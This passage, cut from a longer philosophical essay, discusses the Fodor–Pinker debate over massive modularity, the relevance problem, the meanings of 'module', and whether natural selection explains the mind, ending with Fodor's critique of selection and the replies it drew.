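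The search is shorter only if the system stops as soon as it has a plausible answer, and sometimes it will stop too early. For example, a man who finds a rock on his carpet beneath a broken window may settle for the physical explanation and overlook a possible link to the evidence he gave in court last week. Without encapsulation, Pinker cannot guarantee a short search, but the search can still usually be short if some mistakes are acceptable. This fits his view that common sense is fallible. His answer to the relevance problem therefore rests largely on heuristics, many of which the specialised systems supply.

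Other defenders of modules have been less willing to make this concession. Carruthers, in *On Fodor's Problem*, keeps modules significantly encapsulated so that their computations remain manageable. Sperber (2001), in *In defense of massive modularity*, even took Fodor's new arguments to favour massive modularity on the whole.

Barrett (2005), in *Enzymatic computation and cognitive modularity*, offers a model of how specialised systems could work without barriers. An enzyme floats among thousands of kinds of molecule but acts only on those that fit its shape, and its products may then fit other enzymes. In a mind like this, many systems would share a pool of representations, and each would act only on those that fitted it. Nothing would have to send a representation to the right system, so the model avoids Fodor's argument about triangles and squares, which assumes that something must. But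 an enzyme needs a molecule that already has the right shape. If a system for detecting cheats acts only on representations of social exchanges, some earlier process must have represented the handing over of the note as an exchange, the step Fodor said nobody understood.

### Two meanings of "module"

Pinker attributes part of the disagreement to the word "module", which Fodor uses for encapsulated systems and evolutionary psychologists use for systems with a specialised function. Fodor agreed that these were different. In his 2005 reply, quoted in Pietraszewski and Wertz's *Why Evolutionary Psychology Should Abandon Modularity* (2021), he complained that psychologists had for decades confused modularity with "functional individuation", or dividing the mind into parts by what each part does. "It really is time to stop," he wrote. Since 1983 he had assumed that thinking involves many parts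 with different functions, so he could have accepted Pinker's two dozen systems and still asked how each one finds the beliefs it needs.

Pietraszewski and Wertz think the whole debate rests on a confusion between levels of description. At the intentional level, a person sees, remembers and decides. At the functional level, there are only mechanisms that turn inputs into outputs, and many of these together produce the sense of being a self. They argue that Fodor's modules make sense only at the intentional level, as the parts of the mind that "you" do not control. At the functional level, no mechanism has access to everything, so none is more encapsulated than another. They advise evolutionary psychologists to stop using the word "module".

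The relevance problem arises even if there is no self, though Fodor's question about who corrects the moon does make this diagnosis understandable. People's knowledge of astronomy affects what they say about the size of the moon, while most of their other knowledge does not. A psychologist who describes only mechanisms still has to explain how the relevant knowledge, rather than the rest, has this effect.

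Philosophers still use the word "modularity". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009, revised July 2025) describes the evolutionary psychologists' conception of it as less stringent than Fodor's. In *Making sense of the modularity debate*, Egeland (2024) objects that Pietraszewski and Wertz overlook a third meaning, which is common on both sides: many researchers call a system a module if it is domain-specific, meaning that it deals with a narrow range of subject matter. A system that recognises only faces is domain-specific whether or not it can draw on what the viewer knows.

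Egeland thinks only observation and experiment can settle whether all mental systems are domain-specific, and he suggests studying intelligence. If a general ability contributes to many kinds of task, people who do well at one kind should tend to do well at others. They do, but this doesn't settle the question. Pietraszewski and Wertz point out that people make chairs and canoes by different processes that can share tools, such as hammers and saws. If specialised mental systems also share some of their parts, a person whose shared parts work well will tend to do well at many tasks, even without a general-purpose reasoner.

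## Whether evolution explains how the mind works

If the mind contains many specialised systems, something must have made them specialised. Pinker thinks natural selection did. Fodor, though also a nativist, denies that innate structure must be an adaptation. In his 1998 review he wrote that this step from nativism to psychological Darwinism was dividing the New Rationalists, and that many cognitive scientists, himself included, did not accept it.

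Fodor doubts that the mind is an adaptation, and also that it would matter much to psychology if it were. Few critics of evolutionary psychology go that far. Woodward and Cowie, in *The Mind is not (just) a System of Modules*, write that virtually all of the programme's most vigorous critics accept that natural selection profoundly shaped the mind. These critics dispute, among other things, how much psychologists gain by starting from evolution.

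### From an ape's brain to a human one

Pinker's main argument is that the mind is complex and that only natural selection can explain how complex living things evolve. Fodor replies in the review that the mind's complexity is beside the point. Human behaviour evolved because brains changed, so what matters is how much an ape's brain had to change to become a human one. A giraffe with a slightly longer neck can reach slightly higher fruit, so selection could plausibly have stretched giraffes' necks bit by bit. But nobody knows how an ape's behaviour would change if its brain became a little bigger, denser or more folded, and Fodor writes that "maybe the ape turns into us."

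Fodor overstates our ignorance when he adds that nobody even knows which brain structures our cognitive capacities depend on. Pinker mentions neurological disorders that leave people unable to recognise faces but still able to recognise other objects, and such cases link particular abilities to the brain. But they do not show how many changes separate an ape's brain from ours, so they do not refute Fodor's main point.

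Pinker answers it by distinguishing complexity from adaptive complexity, by which he means an improbable arrangement that does something useful. A chance change in brain development could easily add neurons or tangle the connections further, but it is much less likely to make the brain better at choosing mates, forming alliances or avoiding poisons. The molecules that guide a growing nerve fibre cannot respond to how well the adult animal will get on with its allies. Selection responds to such effects over generations because animals with more useful brains leave more offspring.

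Fodor had conceded something similar in his 2000 book. He asked readers to imagine cutting up the Manhattan telephone directory and pairing the names with the numbers at random. On average, only one person would get the right number, however large the directory. Fodor argued that a small accident in the brain similarly could not give a creature many true beliefs about its surroundings. Pinker says the same applies to mechanisms that suit an animal to its surroundings, because nearly all possible arrangements of the animal's parts would be useless or fatal.

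Whether this argument works against Fodor depends on what changed between apes and humans. If people have many new abilities, each fitted to a different feature of the world, they did not get them all by one accident. But apes already have memory, good eyesight and some grasp of what other apes are trying to do, and a single change that let them combine these might have been useful in many ways at once. That would be like adding an index to a correct directory, which is much easier than getting the numbers right by luck. Selection would still explain how the older parts arose and why the change spread, but it would not have produced a separate human mental organ for each kind of problem, as Pinker supposes it did.

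### From modules to selection

The directory also illustrates Fodor's claim that a mind full of innate modules must have evolved by selection, because chance could not have produced it. He does not accept the reverse inference that if the mind is an adaptation, it must be massively modular.

Samir Okasha (2003), in *Fodor on Cognition, Modularity, and Adaptationism*, agrees with Fodor that adaptation does not imply massive modularity. He thinks Fodor is only partly right that modularity implies adaptation, and wrong to claim there is no reason to regard human cognition as an adaptation. He concludes that Fodor has not shown that a broadly Darwinian approach to the mind is indefensible.

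The mind could be an adaptation without being made of modules. A general ability to learn from experience could also have helped our ancestors to raise children, and selection could have favoured it for that reason. The inference from modules to selection is better, but its strength depends on how much the modules contain at birth. If a baby had only an inborn tendency to look at faces and learned everything else about them, chance alone might explain the tendency.

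Fodor makes an exception for language. He accepts that children have detailed innate expectations about grammar, but he thinks these could be correct without selection. They are correct if they match how other people speak, and other people were born with the same expectations. If a chance change altered everyone's expectations, it would alter their languages too, and the two would still match.

Okasha rejects this exception. One difficulty is that a grammar could match everyone else's and still be a poor way of saying who did what to whom. Fodor has therefore explained why the child's expectations are correct, but not why human grammar is so useful. Pinker and Bloom (1990) had already argued that grammar evolved by ordinary natural selection. Critics had cited its arbitrary features as evidence against this, but Pinker and Bloom replied that arbitrary conventions are adaptive as long as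 people share them. A country can drive on either side of the road, for example, as long as everyone there uses the same side.

### Jones and his umbrella

Fodor also thinks that psychological Darwinists misunderstand people's motives. In the review, he calls their view a kind of conspiracy theory, because it explains behaviour by an interest that people do not acknowledge. Such explanations can be good. If Jones shreds exactly the files that would incriminate him, and does it in the middle of the night, he is probably destroying evidence, even if he says he is making confetti.

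Behaviour is much weaker evidence of a motive when a different motive would make the same behaviour reasonable. Jones may carry an umbrella because he wants to stay dry, or because he is returning it to its owner. Parents who wanted to spread their genes would look after their children, but so would parents who simply cared about them. Fodor sees no need for a further motive behind the caring, since people must want some things for their own sake.

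Fodor finds the mistake throughout *How the Mind Works*. Pinker writes that we value our friends because they would have a selfish stake in rescuing us from trouble. He also suggests that fiction supplies a catalogue of dilemmas we might face one day, such as what to do about an uncle who may have killed our father and married our mother. Fodor asks whether he should also prepare for a dilemma from Wagner, in which he has paid giants for his new castle with a magic ring and then needs the ring back to stay immortal.

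Fodor quotes an answer from Pinker's book. Pinker writes that animals do not try to spread their genes, and that most people know nothing about genetics. People love their children because they can't help it. Only "the metaphorical motives of the genes that built the person" are selfish, and those genes "try" to spread themselves by wiring brains so that animals love their kin. Fodor finds this much more plausible but denies that a psychological Darwinist can say it. If the explanation ends with genes wiring animals to love their kin, Pinker has said only that this love is innate, which every nativist already believed.

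Two nativists can agree that parental love is innate but disagree about how it became so. One might think that it spread because loving parents raised more children who survived, and the other that it was a side effect of larger brains. Neither has to suppose that parents secretly want anything except their children's welfare. So Pinker can deny that people are trying to spread their genes and still hold that parental love is an adaptation.

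The claim about selection also leads to predictions that nativism alone does not. A nativist could accept an innate fear of anything, including hair dryers. If our innate fears are adaptations, they should concern things that endangered our ancestors, which fits Pinker's example of snakes and seatbelts. He also suggests that the mind assumes the people we grow up with are our siblings. If so, unrelated children raised together should have little sexual interest in each other as adults. Someone who believed only that sexual aversion to siblings is innate would have no particular reason to expect this.

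Fodor's umbrella example is more of a problem when applied to selection than to motives. A trait that could have helped our ancestors in one way may have spread because it helped them in another, or because it came with another trait. Even if stories prepare people for dilemmas, that is weak evidence that a taste for stories spread for this reason. Pinker accepts that not every mental trait is an adaptation, and he regards music and religion as by-products. His account of fear is more convincing than his account of fiction because it explains why some dangers frighten people and others don't.

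### True beliefs and useful ones

In the 2000 book, Fodor objects to the idea that the mind's ultimate function is to promote reproduction. He thinks nothing in biology even suggests that cognition has any function except to arrive at true beliefs. Pinker answers that many human beliefs are systematically false. People believe that a ball swinging round on a rope will fly off in a spiral if someone cuts the rope, that they are above average in every desirable way, and that powdered rhinoceros horn cures impotence.

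Pinker gives five reasons why selection might produce minds that don't always find the truth. Finding the truth takes time and energy, so a rough answer can be more useful. For example, there is no point in spending twenty minutes working out a shortcut that saves ten. Outside logic and mathematics, the mind also has to rely on assumptions about the world, which can mislead it when the world changes. The other three reasons concern what people can gain from a belief whether or not it is true. People win allies by sharing their group's beliefs. They also show off their intellect by holding clever and extravagant beliefs, which Pinker says explains much of academic life. Finally, the best liars believe their own lies, so selection may have favoured some self-deception.

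Fodor could accept the points about effort and assumptions. Eyes are for seeing even though illusions can fool them, and a mind designed to find the truth in limited time would also have to guess. The social benefits are a more serious objection, because people could gain them from false beliefs even if the truth took no effort to find. But this is a hypothesis about what selection might have favoured. Pinker offers little evidence for it in the article, and it could not apply to most beliefs. A man who deceives himself about his courage still needs to know where his enemies are. Pinker agrees that the mind is reliable about everyday objects and about what friends and relatives want, and he calls the idea of a mind designed for truth "not completely wrong".

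Even if Fodor is right about truth, the mind could still be an adaptation. True beliefs help animals find food and avoid predators, so selection could have favoured minds good at finding the truth. Cognition would then contribute to reproduction by producing true beliefs, just as the heart does by pumping blood.

### Botany and the heart

Fodor also asks why a theory of the mind should have anything to do with a theory of evolution. He says that psychologists do not expect much help from botany, and that nobody studies the geography of the moon to learn about cell division. Pinker replies that although the brain is not a plant, it is a living thing, so evolutionary biology covers it. He also lists many fields that join two sciences, such as biochemistry and geophysics.

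However, two fields can overlap in subject matter without one helping to explain the other. In another of Fodor's examples, everyone a demographer counts is made of particles, but quantum mechanics does not help predict birth rates. So Pinker needs cases in which evolutionary theory has helped psychologists. His examples include the hypotheses that gratitude, guilt and anger evolved to police the exchange of favours, and that people find signs of health and fertility beautiful. He says that such work gave psychologists new ideas to test about traits that had seemed to have no function.

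Language is a less promising case. Collins points out that linguists want to know what speakers know about their language, how they learn it and how they use it. He cannot see how the answers would depend on whether language evolved gradually or visitors from Alpha Centauri altered our ancestors' DNA. He notes that even Pinker and Bloom called their thesis about the evolution of grammar "boring", and he thinks they did so because it has no effect on how linguists work.

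Fodor's last example is the heart, whose function would still be to pump blood even if Darwin turned out to be completely wrong about the origin of species. William Harvey described how the heart does this in 1628, more than two centuries before Darwin published his theory. Fodor concludes that psychologists can likewise say what a mental system is for without mentioning natural selection.

Pinker agrees that function and selection are logically independent, and he welcomes the point. If "function" meant whatever selection had favoured, it would be circular to say that selection explains why organs have functions. But he thinks scientists should want to know how something as improbable as a heart came to exist. The only explanations he can think of besides selection are a designer and a mysterious force by which future benefits affect the present. He suspects that Fodor doesn't care how such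 organs came to exist.

Pinker also argues that selection limits the functions a psychologist can sensibly propose. Selection could not have produced a trait that benefits only another species, such as a saddle on a horse, or one that was useful only in a later environment, such as an innate ability to read or concept of a carburettor. Harvey could work out what the heart does by examining hearts, but the function of guilt or disgust is often less obvious, so these limits are more useful to a psychologist than they would have been to him.

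### Fodor's attack on natural selection

In October 2007, Fodor attacked the theory of natural selection itself in the London Review of Books. He extended the attack in *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010), written with Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini. He still accepted that species descend from common ancestors but denied that selection explains their traits. Polar bears, for example, are white and match their surroundings. Breeders could say which of these traits they wanted, but Fodor argued that natural selection has no mind and cannot prefer one to the other when they always occur together. He concluded that the theory cannot determine which trait the bears were selected for.

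Several philosophers and biologists objected to Fodor's argument in letters to the London Review of Books. Jerry Coyne and Philip Kitcher imagined that all the bears with a helpful variation happened to be born on a Thursday. They argued that biologists would not have to conclude that selection had favoured Thursday births, because the day made no difference to the bears' success. Fodor answered that he was asking how selection could favour one of two traits that occur together, not how biologists could tell which one it had favoured.

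Peter Godfrey-Smith, in *It Got Eaten* (2010), responds with the example of an animal whose outer colour always goes with the colour of a hidden internal part. Predators spot and eat the badly camouflaged animals, and the internal colour plays no part in these deaths. Selection therefore favours the better outer colour, and the internal colour that goes with it merely becomes common too. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini had accepted that only one of the two traits might cause animals to reproduce more, but they thought selection needed some further way to distinguish them. Godfrey-Smith replies that nothing further is needed, because selection consists only of such facts about life, death and reproduction.

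His reply seems right, and Fodor's earlier argument also suggests that Fodor needed natural selection. Fodor believed that vision depends on innate modules and had said that chance could not have filled such modules with accurate information. Yet in January 2008 he wrote in the London Review of Books that he did not claim to have an alternative explanation of adaptations, "only that there had better be one sooner or later".
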